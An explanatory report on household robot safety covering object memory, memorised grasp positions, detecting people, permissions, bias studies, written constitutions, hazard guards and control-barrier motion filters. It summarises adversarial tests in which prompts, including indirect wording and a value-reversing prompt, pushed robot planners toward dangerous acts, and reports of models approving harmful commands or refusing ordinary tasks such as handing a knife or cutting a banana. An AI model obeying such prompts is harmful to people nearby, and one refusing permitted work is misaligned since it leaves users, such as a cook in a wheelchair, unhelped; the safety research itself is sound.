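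A robot should therefore delete an outdated entry from its current map but keep the sighting in a log. The log needs little storage, under 75 kilobytes a day. But it also records the family's life in detail, including which resident was in which room, so the family would have good reason to ask who can read it.

### Objects that are hidden, transparent or alike

An object can be missing from the camera's view because it has gone or because something is in front of it. Fu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Level Refinable Semantic Mapping for Spatial Understanding*, developed a more careful successor to DynaMem's deletion rule. Their system stores each object as a cloud of points, each with its own confidence score, and compares the distance to each point with what the camera now measures along the same line:

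- If the two distances match, the camera can see a surface there. The score rises if the detector still finds the object at that point and falls if it doesn't.
- If the point is nearer than the measured surface, the camera has seen through it, and the score falls.
- If the point is further away, something is blocking the view, and the score stays the same.

A pan stays in memory when somebody stands in front of it. In real-world tests, a robot using the map succeeded in 82.4% of object searches.

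No such rule can add an object that the camera has never seen, such as a knife under a cushion or pills in a drawer. Liu and colleagues list searching cabinets and drawers as future work. Until a robot can do that, it has to treat closed and covered places as unknown instead of empty.

A depth camera often measures the wall behind a transparent object, such as a drinking glass, instead of the object. The stored points of the glass are then nearer to the camera than the measured surface, just as they would be if someone had taken the glass away. A rule that clears moved objects could therefore delete the stored points of the full glass of water that is still on the family's counter. A second look may not help, because the camera is likely to make the same mistake again. The 6% calculated above for two failed looks would then be much too low.

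Robots can also confuse similar objects. Liu and colleagues found that feature vectors often fail to capture how words fit together, so a search for a red bowl could lead to a blue one. Language models that took pictures as input were better at such distinctions but could handle only a few pictures at a time. On the recorded scenes, combining the two methods scored 74.5%, more than either alone.

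When two objects are identical, the robot sometimes can't tell which is which. If a chair disappears and several identical chairs are in the room, Fu and colleagues' system leaves the missing chair's identity undecided, whereas HiPer assigns identities more readily. HiPer wrongly matched 93% of the objects that were new to a simulated home with objects it had already seen, partly because the simulator draws all objects of a type the same way. In the real scans, it still did this for 60% of new objects.

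Mistaking one object for another is harmless with chairs but can be dangerous with mugs. If the robot has recorded one of two identical white mugs as empty and someone then fills the other with boiling tea, the robot could confuse them and pour the tea into the sink while a child is washing their hands. It is safer for the robot to check whether a mug is empty each time than to rely on a record of which mug it is.

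### Reaching for where the object was in training

A robot's arm can go to the wrong place even when the robot's memory is perfect. Training also encodes where things usually are in the policy's parameters, and this information is spread across them, so there is no separate entry to delete.

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Nearly all VLA developers report a LIBERO score. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks repeat the training tasks, with the objects moved too slightly for a person to notice. A policy can therefore score well by repeating movements it has memorised.

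Zhou and colleagues changed the tasks in five ways: the look of the objects, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the background. They gave three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, 50 attempts at each task. Models that had scored above 90% on the standard test scored as low as 0% on the changed tasks. On one group of tasks with moved objects, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped sharply once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place in the simulator, while the rate for π0.5 dropped sharply at about 0.4.

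The way the models failed is more worrying than their scores. When the researchers removed the salad dressing, the arm still went to its usual place and closed on nothing. When they put a can of soup there, the arm picked up the soup. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. In a kitchen, the arm could grab a bottle of bleach or a child's hand that happened to be in the usual place.

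*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of ten models, which also produced a benchmark of 10,030 tasks with seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the models.

| Model | Standard test | Objects moved or added | Camera moved | Arm starts in a different pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 31.6 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 77.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
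| π0 | 94.2 | 70.4 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 70.3 | 66.4 | 24.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 34.3 | 4.3 | 50.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 76.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 |

π0 scored 0% with moved objects in one study and 70.4% in the other, probably mainly because Fei and colleagues' 70.4% combines two changes. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene barely affected π0 and several other models, but moving the target object sharply lowered their scores. The studies may also have moved objects by different distances, so a claim that a policy "copes with moved objects" means little unless it says how far they were moved.

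The last two columns matter in a home even if nobody touches anything, because a robot on wheels rarely parks in exactly the same spot twice. If it stops ten centimetres to the left of yesterday's position, every object on the counter has moved relative to its arm.

More varied training helps with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its success rate with moved or added objects rose only from 68.7% to 77.6%.

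Newer models do better overall. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points more than π0.5, while the best overall score in Fei and colleagues' study was 79.5%. The comparison is loose because the training may have differed. ΔWAM also reached 96.2% when the arm started in a different pose, a change that made most of the earlier models fail. But the paper states that its method does not by itself solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects, both of which are common when a family moves house or tidies up.

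The LIBERO results show that a high score in familiar scenes is no evidence that a policy is using what the camera sees. They do not show that every current robot works from memorised positions. Developers trained the LIBERO models on a narrow set of simulated scenes, which encourages memorising, whereas π0.7 followed instructions in real kitchens that were not in its training data.

### What a second look fixes, and what it costs

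The best way for a robot to deal with an outdated record of an object's location is to look again just before acting. If people move a mug every four hours on average, there is a 39% chance that it is no longer where the robot saw it two hours ago. If the robot looks ten seconds before grasping, the chance is about 0.07%. That figure would be higher in a kitchen full of people making breakfast, but looking again would still greatly reduce the risk.

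Checking for moved objects takes time. DynaMem's robot stops every 0.7 to 1 metre to scan the room and plan again, so an eight-metre trip to the kitchen takes 8 to 11 scans. If each scan took three seconds, the robot would spend about half a minute standing still. Searching for a missing object takes longer because the robot has to visit other rooms. In the homes in Wang and Srivastava's study, a robot handling eight requests a day looked into 8.9 to 10.9 rooms, so most searches ended in the first room it checked.

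A robot can save time by checking only what matters for the task. In *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (2026), a robot with a camera on its hand visited a room four times. A large shelf was close to a table on some visits and further away on others. Each time, the robot turned the camera towards the shelf and corrected its map before choosing a route. It drove around the outside when the shelf was close to the table and passed on the inner side when there was more space.

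A second look helps much less when the policy has memorised positions. The arms in Zhou and colleagues' tests received new images throughout and still closed on empty air. The developer needs a separate check that compares where the detector finds the object with where the gripper is heading, and stops the arm if the two are too far apart. This check would take very little time, but it would repeat the detector's mistakes. If the detector missed objects 20% of the time, as Canh and colleagues assume, the check would interrupt one in five good grasps, and a family might soon want to turn it off.

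## What goes wrong when the robot meets people it does not know?

A robot has to notice that a person is there, predict how they will move and decide how to treat their requests. Before reaching for a mug, it can look again to check that the mug is still there. A second look helps less with people, because they can walk into the arm's path right afterwards and because they also give the robot orders.

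Each of these tasks changes with the person, and a robot can do well at one and badly at another. It might see a toddler clearly but expect her to stay seated, and so swing its arm over the spot she crawls to. Or it might follow a guest around the kitchen without losing sight of him, then open the medicine cupboard just because he asked.

| Who is there | Noticing them | Predicting their movement | Treating their requests |
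|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling child | Low down, often behind furniture or below the camera's view | Changes direction suddenly and heads for whatever looks interesting | Can't understand a warning or judge what is safe to ask for |
| Wheelchair user | A detector trained on standing people may see only a chair | Can't sidestep, and needs space to turn or back away | Has the same authority as any other adult |
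| Unsteady older person | Easy to see when standing, harder on the floor after a fall | Moves slowly but may lurch and grab the nearest support | Has the same authority as any other adult, even when asking slowly or unclearly |
| Visitor | Easy to see, but may arrive without warning | May come close out of curiosity, or not know the robot can move | Needs some help, but shouldn't control the household |
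| Pet | Small, fast and invisible to a detector that looks only for people | May chase the arm or sleep under the wheels | Gives no orders and can't follow any |

### Noticing that somebody is there

When Google released its planner Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026, it published results from Human Proximity, which Hansen and Xu describe as a test of a model's spatial awareness in detecting people. According to Utomo's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells AI support agents, ER 2 scored 93.0% at a distance of one metre and its predecessor, ER 1.6, scored 51.1%. Two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.4%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (77.1%), scored in between. The exact figures are second-hand because Google's announcement gives the scores only in a chart, and the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), refers to that chart.

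If they are right, ER 2 is a big improvement. ER 1.6 may have been close to useless for this purpose, because a model could score 50% by guessing if the test asks a yes-or-no question and half the correct answers are yes.

The model can report a person who isn't there, which stops the arm for no reason, or miss a person who is there, which leaves the arm moving. An accuracy score doesn't show which error is more common. Suppose ER 2 misses 7% of the people who come within a metre. In a kitchen where people come that close 50 times a day, it would miss them three or four times a day. Most of these misses would be harmless, because the arm would be elsewhere or the next picture would show the person. But ER 2 could also miss someone leaning over the counter while the arm is moving a pan.

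An average detection rate can also hide lower rates for the people most at risk. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites audits in which the person detectors used in social robots were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. For example, a hypothetical model that detected 95% of adults and 75% of children would still detect 93% of people in a test where one person in ten was a child.

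Even a perfect detector can react too late if it receives images too slowly. Utomo reports that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one image per second. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second could be outside the one-metre limit in one image and touching the arm by the next. This is another reason to have a guard that is separate from the planner. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) argues that a simple monitoring program can enforce a fixed rule, such as halting when a person is within half a metre, without a language model. The language model is more useful for working out whether the shape near the arm is a child or a bin.

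Google does not present its planner as a safety device. Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the older Gemini Robotics 1.5, calls stopping for people "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". ER 2's model card forbids safety-critical uses such as healthcare, where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. That seems to rule out helping a frail person out of bed.

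In November 2026, Google announced a further improvement, Gemini Robotics 2.5, which steers the robot around hazards while it works. According to NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe*, the model raised safe task completion near people by 43% in Google's evaluations. A starting rate of 50%, for example, would rise to about 72% if the gain is relative or 93% if it is in percentage points.

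### Predicting where people will go

The simplest prediction is that people will keep moving at the same velocity, so someone at position *x* with velocity *v* will be at *x* + *vt* after *t* seconds. This works well for an adult walking down an office corridor. But if the person accelerates at a rate *a*, the prediction is wrong by ½*at*². For a child who suddenly runs off from standing still, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the error is 25 centimetres after half a second and 1 metre after one second.

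A more cautious robot could assume that the child might run in any direction. At a top speed of two metres per second, she could be anywhere within two metres of her starting point after one second. That covers most of a kitchen, so the robot would hardly move while she was in the room. To be useful, it has to rule out some of the places she could go by making assumptions about how she moves.

A robot's assumptions based on healthy adults can be dangerous for other people. An older person who loses their balance may grab the robot's arm, and if the robot treats the hand as an obstacle and pulls away, the person may fall. In a narrow hallway, a robot might wait for a wheelchair user to step aside when the robot should reverse instead.

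A robot can also react quickly when somebody gets close, without making predictions. In *Tripwire* (2026), a language model writes small monitoring programs that run while the policy moves the robot's arm. One program repeatedly checks whether a person's hand or arm is close to the robot, so that the system can interrupt the movement.

The researchers tested this in 168 scenes in which a person disturbed the robot's work. Using a policy called XR, the robot touched the person in 86 scenes when the policy ran alone, in 66 under an ordinary AI agent and in 32 with the monitoring programs. Even with the programs, it touched someone in about one scene in five. It also finished fewer tasks. With the programs running, 42% of the scenes with a person ended with neither a contact nor a completed task, compared with 27% of scenes when nobody was there.

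The choice of language model also mattered. In a smaller comparison of 40 scenes, the system completed 15 tasks with GPT-6.1 Sol and 13 with another model, but contacts occurred in 9 scenes with GPT-6.1 Sol and 17 with the other model. A buyer who compared only success rates would miss the difference in contacts.

### Whose orders count?

An office can give its robot a list of staff and what each of them may ask for. Few families will write such a list, and a robot that obeys any voice it hears will obey a six-year-old. It makes more sense to attach permissions to actions as well as to people:

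- Anyone, including a child or a guest, may tell the robot to stop or keep away from them.
- Guests may ask for things that are easy to undo and mainly affect themselves, such as a glass of water or their coat.
- An adult of the household has to approve anything that involves medicines, blades or heat, opens a locked place, reveals private information or changes the robot's settings.
- Nobody, including the owner, may use the robot to hurt, restrain or secretly watch another person.

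The last rule is needed because the person in charge of the robot may be dangerous. Azeem and colleagues cite warnings that an abusive partner could use a household robot for surveillance or physical abuse. If that partner were the registered owner, a robot that simply obeyed its owner would help with the abuse.

Instructions can also conflict when everyone means well. One parent might ask the robot to bring the soup to the table while the other tells it to leave the pot on the stove. If the robot always follows the latest instruction, whoever speaks last controls it. It would do better to leave the pot where it is, tell the parents that their instructions conflict and wait for them to agree. If one instruction is clearly less risky, the robot can follow it in the meantime. "Stop" should take priority over everything else, but the robot may first have to put down what it is carrying.

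A robot that refuses anything risky near people can't do much of the work it is for. *LEASH* (2026) tested a real robot arm on moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never completed either task safely. Many of the trials failed because the robot never started the required movement. In simulation, the two GPT models had rarely declined such tasks. Refusing to move a cleaver around somebody's hand is reasonable, but a cook in a wheelchair who can't reach the knife drawer needs the robot to pass the knife.

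Permissions also fail if a person can word a prompt so that the planner ignores them. Google tested this with 1,500 prompts designed to make a robot do something dangerous. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, the safety rate was 73.5% for ER 2 and 98.8% for a system using Gemini 4 Argon. If every prompt counted equally, about 400 attempts succeeded against ER 2 and 18 against the newer system. That is much better, but someone who can try many times could still get a dangerous prompt through.

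### How language models treated different people

The study by Azeem, Hundt and colleagues is the best-known test of how language models might treat strangers when directing robots. They first posted it in June 2024. Robotics 24/7's *LLM-driven robots risk enacting discrimination, violence and unlawful actions* reports that it appeared in the October 2025 edition of the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. An entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, Promptfoo's *LLM Robot Bias & Violence* (2024), lists the models tested as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

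For the first part of the study, the researchers wrote 16 prompts, each describing a decision a robot had to make about a person. In one prompt, a factory robot had to predict whether its trust in someone should be low, medium or high. In others, a robot had to decide how far to stand from a person, how urgently to rescue them or which of two people to ask to carry a heavy box. The researchers then added descriptions of the people, such as "a child", "an older adult", "a wheelchair user" or a nationality.

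For each prompt *i*, the researchers calculated the probability *p*(*l* | *i*) that the model assigned to each possible answer *l*, and took the most probable answer as the robot's decision. They did not ask the model to explain its choice. When the prompt named two people, they ran it in both orders and averaged the results, because a model may favour the person named first.

The models treated people unequally depending on how they were described. They labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". According to Promptfoo's summary, some groups also received a lower rescue priority.

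In the second part of the study, the researchers gave the models harmful instructions in ordinary language. According to IMPO's *Popular AI Models Aren’t Ready to Safely Power Robots*, they based these instructions on research and FBI reports about abuse that uses technology, such as stalking with hidden cameras. Some instructions stated the harm openly, while others only implied it. Models accepted instructions that included sexual predation and taking away a person's mobility aid. A robot that took someone's wheelchair could trap them in their own home.

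Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. That is reason enough not to let any of them control a robot without other protection. The result doesn't show how often a model would approve such a command, and all the models on Promptfoo's list are several generations old.

No robot moved in these tests. Azeem and colleagues used a method that normally multiplies the probability of each answer by the chance that the robot can carry it out, but they set that chance to 1 for every action. A real robot might be too clumsy to take away a wheelchair, or a guard might stop it. The researchers also put the personal descriptions into the prompts, even when they were irrelevant. A robot might never receive such a description, although it could get one from a conversation or infer one from a camera image.

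Testing only text can also make a robot look safer than it is. A model may refuse "stab the baby" but still pass on an instruction that doesn't mention a baby. In one test, Robocurve placed a baby doll and a baguette in front of a robot and told it to stab the object that wasn't the bread, according to Știrile ProTV. Across its tests, Robocurve found that robots crossed the accepted risk threshold 27% of the time, and 88% of the time when researchers blurred the camera images, an effect that text-only tests can't measure.

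### Settings that suit somebody else

Once a robot has spent time with a person, it can use what it has learned about them instead of guessing from a description. Azeem and colleagues describe earlier work in which a language model turned examples of where someone keeps their things into general rules, then applied them to new situations. The planner's prompt can include such rules as text, along with routines such as when the person gets up or takes their pills.

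Suppose an older man lives alone and likes his heart tablets on a low shelf beside the bed. After a few examples, the robot stores the rule "tablets go on the low shelf". This is safe only because no small child lives there, but the rule omits that condition because it wasn't in the examples. If a family with a toddler later moves in and keeps the robot, it may put their medicine on the low shelf too. This can happen without any malfunction, and a test with the first owner would not have revealed the problem.

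The robot could store the reason with each rule and stop using the rule when the reason no longer applies. But a language model can leave out the reason when it rewrites its notes, as happened with the resident's illness in Wang and Srivastava's simulated homes.

When several people are present, the robot can often use the most cautious of their settings. It keeps the distance preferred by the person who wants the most space, and stays within the speed limit of the person who is comfortable with the least speed. A guest with no stored settings gets cautious defaults, which should not depend on a guess about their nationality or religion.

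A wheelchair user may need medicine on a low shelf, where a visiting toddler could reach it. A locked box on that shelf would suit both, but a robot that has learned only about shelf heights won't find that solution. Azeem and colleagues point out that some blind people arrange their belongings very carefully, so moving things can disrupt their lives. If the robot moves a hot kettle out of a child's reach, it has to tell a blind resident, who may otherwise touch it.

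Owners should be able to erase all of these settings when they sell or return the robot. Deleting the stored text removes the rule about the tablets, but if the maker has also retrained the planner on the first owner's routines, some of his habits may remain in its parameters.

### Is it worth recognising individuals?

A robot that recognises people can apply each person's settings, refuse a child's request for the bread knife and remember which resident tends to fall. To do so, it has to store information that identifies them, such as their faces or how they walk.

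In the United States, this can have legal consequences. According to an article by a product liability and privacy lawyer on the legal news site Mondaq, Illinois requires informed written consent before a company collects biometric identifiers, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. A federal rule requires verifiable parental consent for passively collecting data from children under 13. Guests may not have given any consent. According to the same article, remote operators handle 30 to 40% of what 1X's NEO robot does and can see into the buyer's home, so a stranger in California may be watching guests.

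Google's terms are hard to follow when a robot meets new people. According to Utomo, developers must keep identifiable people away from the robot until they have been told about it and have consented, and Google asks for faces to be blurred. A courier at the front door is on camera before anyone can ask for his consent, and blurring his face would prevent the robot from recognising him later. Google also uses data from the free version of ER 2 to improve its products.

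The robot can also misidentify people. If it mistakes a child for her mother in 1% of attempts and the child asks for something forbidden three times a day, she will get it about once a month. Recognition should therefore only be used to make the robot more careful. For a dangerous request, the robot can ask for a code or a confirmation on a parent's phone, which is more reliable and requires no record of anyone's face.

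Most of the safety benefit doesn't depend on knowing who someone is. A robot can keep its arm away from a crawling child without knowing her name, as long as it detects that someone small is on the floor. Even that is not guaranteed. The article on Mondaq lists an inability to reliably tell a child from an adult among the limitations that buyers may need to be warned about. A robot that judges age by height could also mistake a wheelchair user for a child and refuse her orders. When it is unsure, it can give her the extra space it would give a child and still let her use a code to prove that she is in charge.

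## How does what a model sees become a hazard avoided?

Suppose a parent asks a home robot to carry a full cup of water across a desk, past an open laptop. An ordinary collision-avoidance program would let the cup pass ten centimetres above the keyboard, because the cup and laptop would not touch. To protect the laptop, the robot has to treat the space above the laptop as off limits, but only while carrying something that could spill.

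This takes six steps. AI models do some of them, and geometry or control software does the rest.

| Step | For the cup and laptop | What does it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the objects | "Cup of water", "laptop" | A VLM or similar image model |
| Locate them in 3D | The laptop's outline on the desk, in centimetres | Geometry, using a depth camera |
| Infer the danger | Water could spill onto electronics | A VLM or language model |
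| State a rule | Keep the cup out of the space above the laptop | A VLM or language model, in a fixed format |
| Limit the motion or change the plan | Steer the cup around the laptop, or move the laptop first | Control software for the motion, the planner for the plan |
| Check the result | The cup is upright, the laptop hasn't moved and the desk is dry | Geometry for positions, a VLM for spills |

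In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built most of this chain for a real robot arm, with the cup and laptop as their main example.

### From pictures to a rule

The system starts with 50 to 200 pictures of the scene that record both colour and distance. Software divides each picture into objects and gives each object a feature vector, as DynaMem does. It then compares that vector with the vectors of category names in a public dataset and assigns the closest name. It assigns a name even when none fits, so it might label a closed laptop covered in stickers a "book" or a "tray" without any warning.

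Geometry locates the laptop from the distance readings. Together, the points from all the pictures outline the keyboard and the screen.

A language model, GPT-4o, then infers the danger from a short text description of the scene, the name of the held object and the name of one other object. The system queries the model several times about whether a particular arrangement, such as a cup of water above a laptop, is unsafe, and takes the majority answer.

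The answers become rules in a fixed format. The pair {laptop, above} puts the space over the laptop off limits, {laptop, caution} makes the robot slow down as it approaches the laptop, and "constrained rotation" makes it keep the cup upright. If the robot is holding a dry sponge instead, it may take the direct route over the laptop.

All of this depends on the words "cup of water" in the prompt. In a home, the robot would have to find out for itself whether the cup is full, which is hard if the cup is opaque and taller than the camera.

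Brunke and colleagues compared GPT-4o's rules with a list of more than 50 correct ones. When they asked for all the rules at once, GPT-4o produced 78% of the correct rules, and only 29% of the rules it produced were correct. When they asked about one pair of objects at a time, these figures rose to 99% and 60%. The system then missed almost none of the correct rules, but about two in five of its rules were unnecessary, and each could send the arm on a pointless detour. The researchers adjusted the prompt until the results were accurate enough on their validation data, so the system may do worse in an unfamiliar home.

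A developer can connect a model's judgement to the robot's actions by putting rules in the prompt, adding a guard that marks risky areas for the planner, or filtering the arm's movements.

### Written rules in the prompt

The simplest way to make a robot avoid the hazards it sees is to put rules, such as "never hold liquids above electronics", at the top of the planner's prompt. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call a set of such rules a robot constitution. People can read it, argue about it and change it without retraining the model.

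The researchers had AI models generate rules from pictures instead of writing every rule by hand. The process started with a photo of an ordinary home or office. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then wrote several situations for the new picture, with safe and unsafe instructions for each, and rules that would prevent the unsafe ones. One picture with a chainsaw on a table led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

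A constitution made this way can be repetitive or too rigid. To reduce repetition, a program added a rule only if the constitution didn't already cover it and the rule caused no ethical conflict. To make a rule less rigid, a language model invented a case where the rule would give a bad result, then wrote an amendment to handle that case. The model could repeat these steps many times.

The same process produced the first version of the ASIMOV benchmark, which also draws on injury reports from US hospitals. It contains about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, nearly all of them for training. People labelled only 1,140 of the evaluation instructions as desirable or undesirable.

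The researchers tested 339 constitutions with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best one agreed with people's labels 84.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the model without a constitution. However, both figures average two very different tests:

| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Normal prompt | Prompt that reverses good and bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Best constitution on average | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

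In the second test, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to obey its constitution if it had one. Most of the improvement comes from this test. With a normal prompt, the constitution added only 4.1 percentage points, and the wording may explain part of that gain, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. The results are good evidence that written rules help when somebody has corrupted the model's values, but weaker evidence that they improve its everyday judgement.

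On the questions based on injury reports, a short generated constitution raised Gemini's score from 89.74% to 94.67%. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics lowered it to 87.60%. The best constitution in the table above is slow to use and hard for a family to check because it is about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. A 12,545-character version scored 82.3% on average.

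Written rules need interpretation. In a live video test, a model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution had a rule to protect fragile items. A robot with similar rules might refuse to carry a cup.

With the cup, a more basic problem is that this kind of check applies to the instruction, but the danger depends on the route. "Bring the cup to the other side of the desk" breaks no rule. The planner could add "go around the laptop", but the policy that moves the arm might not follow that. Prompt rules work better when the instruction itself is dangerous, as in "put the cup on the laptop".

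Sermanet and colleagues also had a second model check the first one's commands. In seven driving situations where an attacker had already made the first model issue a dangerous command, the second model caught five without a constitution or any special prompting, and all seven with the best constitutions. Seven cases are too few to give a reliable rate. The researchers proposed a physically separate "safety brain" that would check every command before it reaches the robot's body, but did not build one.

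Google does not rely on prompt rules alone. It also trained its planner on ASIMOV examples, according to *Gemini Robotics* (2025).

### A guard that marks the risky area

A VLM may fail to mention the laptop because a cluttered desk contains so many other things. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HomeGuard*, trained a guard to find the relevant objects before it judges the danger. It works in four steps:

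1. It checks whether the instruction is openly harmful, such as "shatter the window".
2. It draws a box around the object the robot will handle, here the cup, and describes its state.
3. It draws boxes around nearby things that could make the task dangerous, here the laptop.
4. It decides whether the task is safe and, if not, names the hazard.

The training data came from photos of real rooms. An image editor made dangerous and safe versions of many scenes, such as a microwave with a metal bowl inside and the same microwave with a ceramic bowl. These pairs teach the model to look for the detail that makes a scene dangerous instead of treating every microwave as a hazard. The model first learned from worked examples, then received rewards for correct verdicts and for bounding boxes that matched the correct ones.

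The larger version of HomeGuard flagged 90.98% of 512 unsafe pictures and raised false alarms on 13.14% of 272 safe ones. It identified the right hazard in only 74.90% of the unsafe pictures, as judged by another AI model, so in about one in six unsafe pictures it raised an alarm for the wrong reason. If it flags a power cable as the hazard instead of a laptop, the robot's planner may move the cable and still carry water over the keyboard.

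When Lu and colleagues trained the smaller version without rewards for accurate boxes, it still flagged about as many unsafe scenes. However, the share in which it named the right hazard fell from 63.72% to 50.98%, and false alarms rose from 21.96% to 42.35%. Measuring only how many unsafe scenes the guard flagged would have missed both changes.

HomeGuard passes its warnings and boxes to the planner. On IS-Bench, a benchmark of household tasks, this raised a planner's success rate from 61.36% to 73.91% and its safe success rate from 29.54% to 45.65%. The share of completed tasks that were completed safely rose from about 48% to 62%, so even with HomeGuard, the planner broke a safety condition in more than a third of the tasks it completed.

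In one demonstration, a robot's planned movement risked pouring liquid over a running laptop. When the laptop was marked with a box, the system moved the laptop out of the way first. Changing the plan is often better than steering carefully around an object, because a clear desk leaves much more room for error.

A box in a flat picture can't show whether the cup will pass above the laptop or in front of it. The larger version's boxes around surrounding hazards also overlapped the correct ones by only about 56% of their combined area. That is probably enough to tell a planner which object matters, but too rough to guide an arm. The guard processes roughly one scene every ten seconds, so if somebody puts a laptop on the desk while the arm is moving, the warning may come too late. Lu and colleagues tested the guard on still hazards, without a physical robot.

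### A filter on the arm's movement

A motion filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes any movement that would break a rule. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) explains the mathematics that most such filters use.

The engineer starts with a safety function, *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the robot. The function is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the cup and laptop, a simple choice is

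*h*(*x*) = *d*(*x*) − *r*

where *d* is the horizontal distance from the centre of the cup to the centre of the laptop, and *r* is the radius of a forbidden zone. The corners of a laptop measuring 34 by 24 centimetres are about 21 centimetres from its centre. Adding 9 centimetres for the width of the cup and for measurement errors gives *r* = 30 centimetres. Because *d* ignores height, the zone is a column that rises from the desk, so the cup can't pass over the laptop at any height.

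The filter then allows only movements that satisfy

*ḣ* ≥ −α*h*

where *ḣ* is the rate of change of *h*, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. In this example, the condition is a speed limit: the cup may approach the laptop at no more than α*h*. If α is 2 per second, the limit is 40 centimetres per second when the cup is 20 centimetres from the zone, 10 centimetres per second when it is 5 centimetres away, and zero at the edge.

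Under this condition, *h* can't fall below *h*(0)e<sup>−α*t*</sup>, where *h*(0) is its starting value. This bound approaches zero but never becomes negative, so a cup that starts outside the zone stays outside it.

Many movements satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to what the policy planned:

*u*<sub>safe</sub> = the *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*<sub>planned</sub>‖², subject to *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

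Here *u* is the velocity of the cup. If *n* is an arrow of length one pointing horizontally from the laptop to the cup, the solution is

*u*<sub>safe</sub> = *u*<sub>planned</sub> + max(0, −α*h* − *n*·*u*<sub>planned</sub>) *n*

Suppose the cup is 10 centimetres from the zone, and the policy would move it at 40 centimetres per second towards the laptop and 30 centimetres per second sideways. At this distance, the filter limits speed towards the laptop to 20 centimetres per second, so it halves that speed and leaves the sideways speed alone. The cup then curves around the zone. If the policy would move the cup straight towards the laptop, the cup slows to a stop just short of the zone, and the planner has to find another route.

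Brunke and colleagues use a shape that fits the laptop better than a circle. They surround its points with a superquadric, which can look like anything from an egg to a box with rounded edges:

*g* = ((*x*/*a*)<sup>2/ε₂</sup> + (*y*/*b*)<sup>2/ε₂</sup>)<sup>ε₂/ε₁</sup> + (*z*/*c*)<sup>2/ε₁</sup>

Here *x*, *y* and *z* give the gripper's position relative to the centre of the shape, ignoring minus signs. *a*, *b* and *c* set the shape's size, and ε₁ and ε₂ set how rounded it is. The value of *g* is below 1 inside the shape and above 1 outside, so *h* = *g* − 1 is negative inside and positive outside. To ban the space above the laptop, the software copies the laptop's points, lifts the copy out of the robot's reach and fits the shape around both sets of points.

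The filter calculates speeds for the arm's seven joints 45 times per second. It also applies similar limits to stop the arm from hitting itself or other objects. If the rule calls for caution, the software lowers the speed limit near the hazard, in one demonstration to a quarter of the normal limit.

### How well the filters worked

Brunke and colleagues recorded how often a robot arm broke a rule while a person steered it. In a scene with a laptop and books, an arm carrying a cup of water was breaking a rule 59.4% of the time with no filter, 41.9% with a filter that only prevented collisions, and 0% with the full filter. The full filter also had no violations in the other seven combinations of scene and object, with five runs each.

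These zeros show that the filter enforced its rules, but not that the rules were right, because the researchers counted violations of rules the system itself had generated. If GPT-4o had left out the rule for the laptop, carrying water over it would not have counted as a violation.

The filter also worked with learned policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped a robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. In a small user study, it didn't seem to slow down people steering the arm, who completed 132 tasks per hour with the filter and 120 without it.

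*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar chain on mobile robots in places they had no map of. Its system, CORE, sends camera images to a VLM, which writes rules such as "the area around the wet-floor sign is unsafe". Another model finds the sign in the image, and CORE then uses a depth camera to place the unsafe area on a grid of 20-centimetre squares. A motion filter keeps the robot out of that area.

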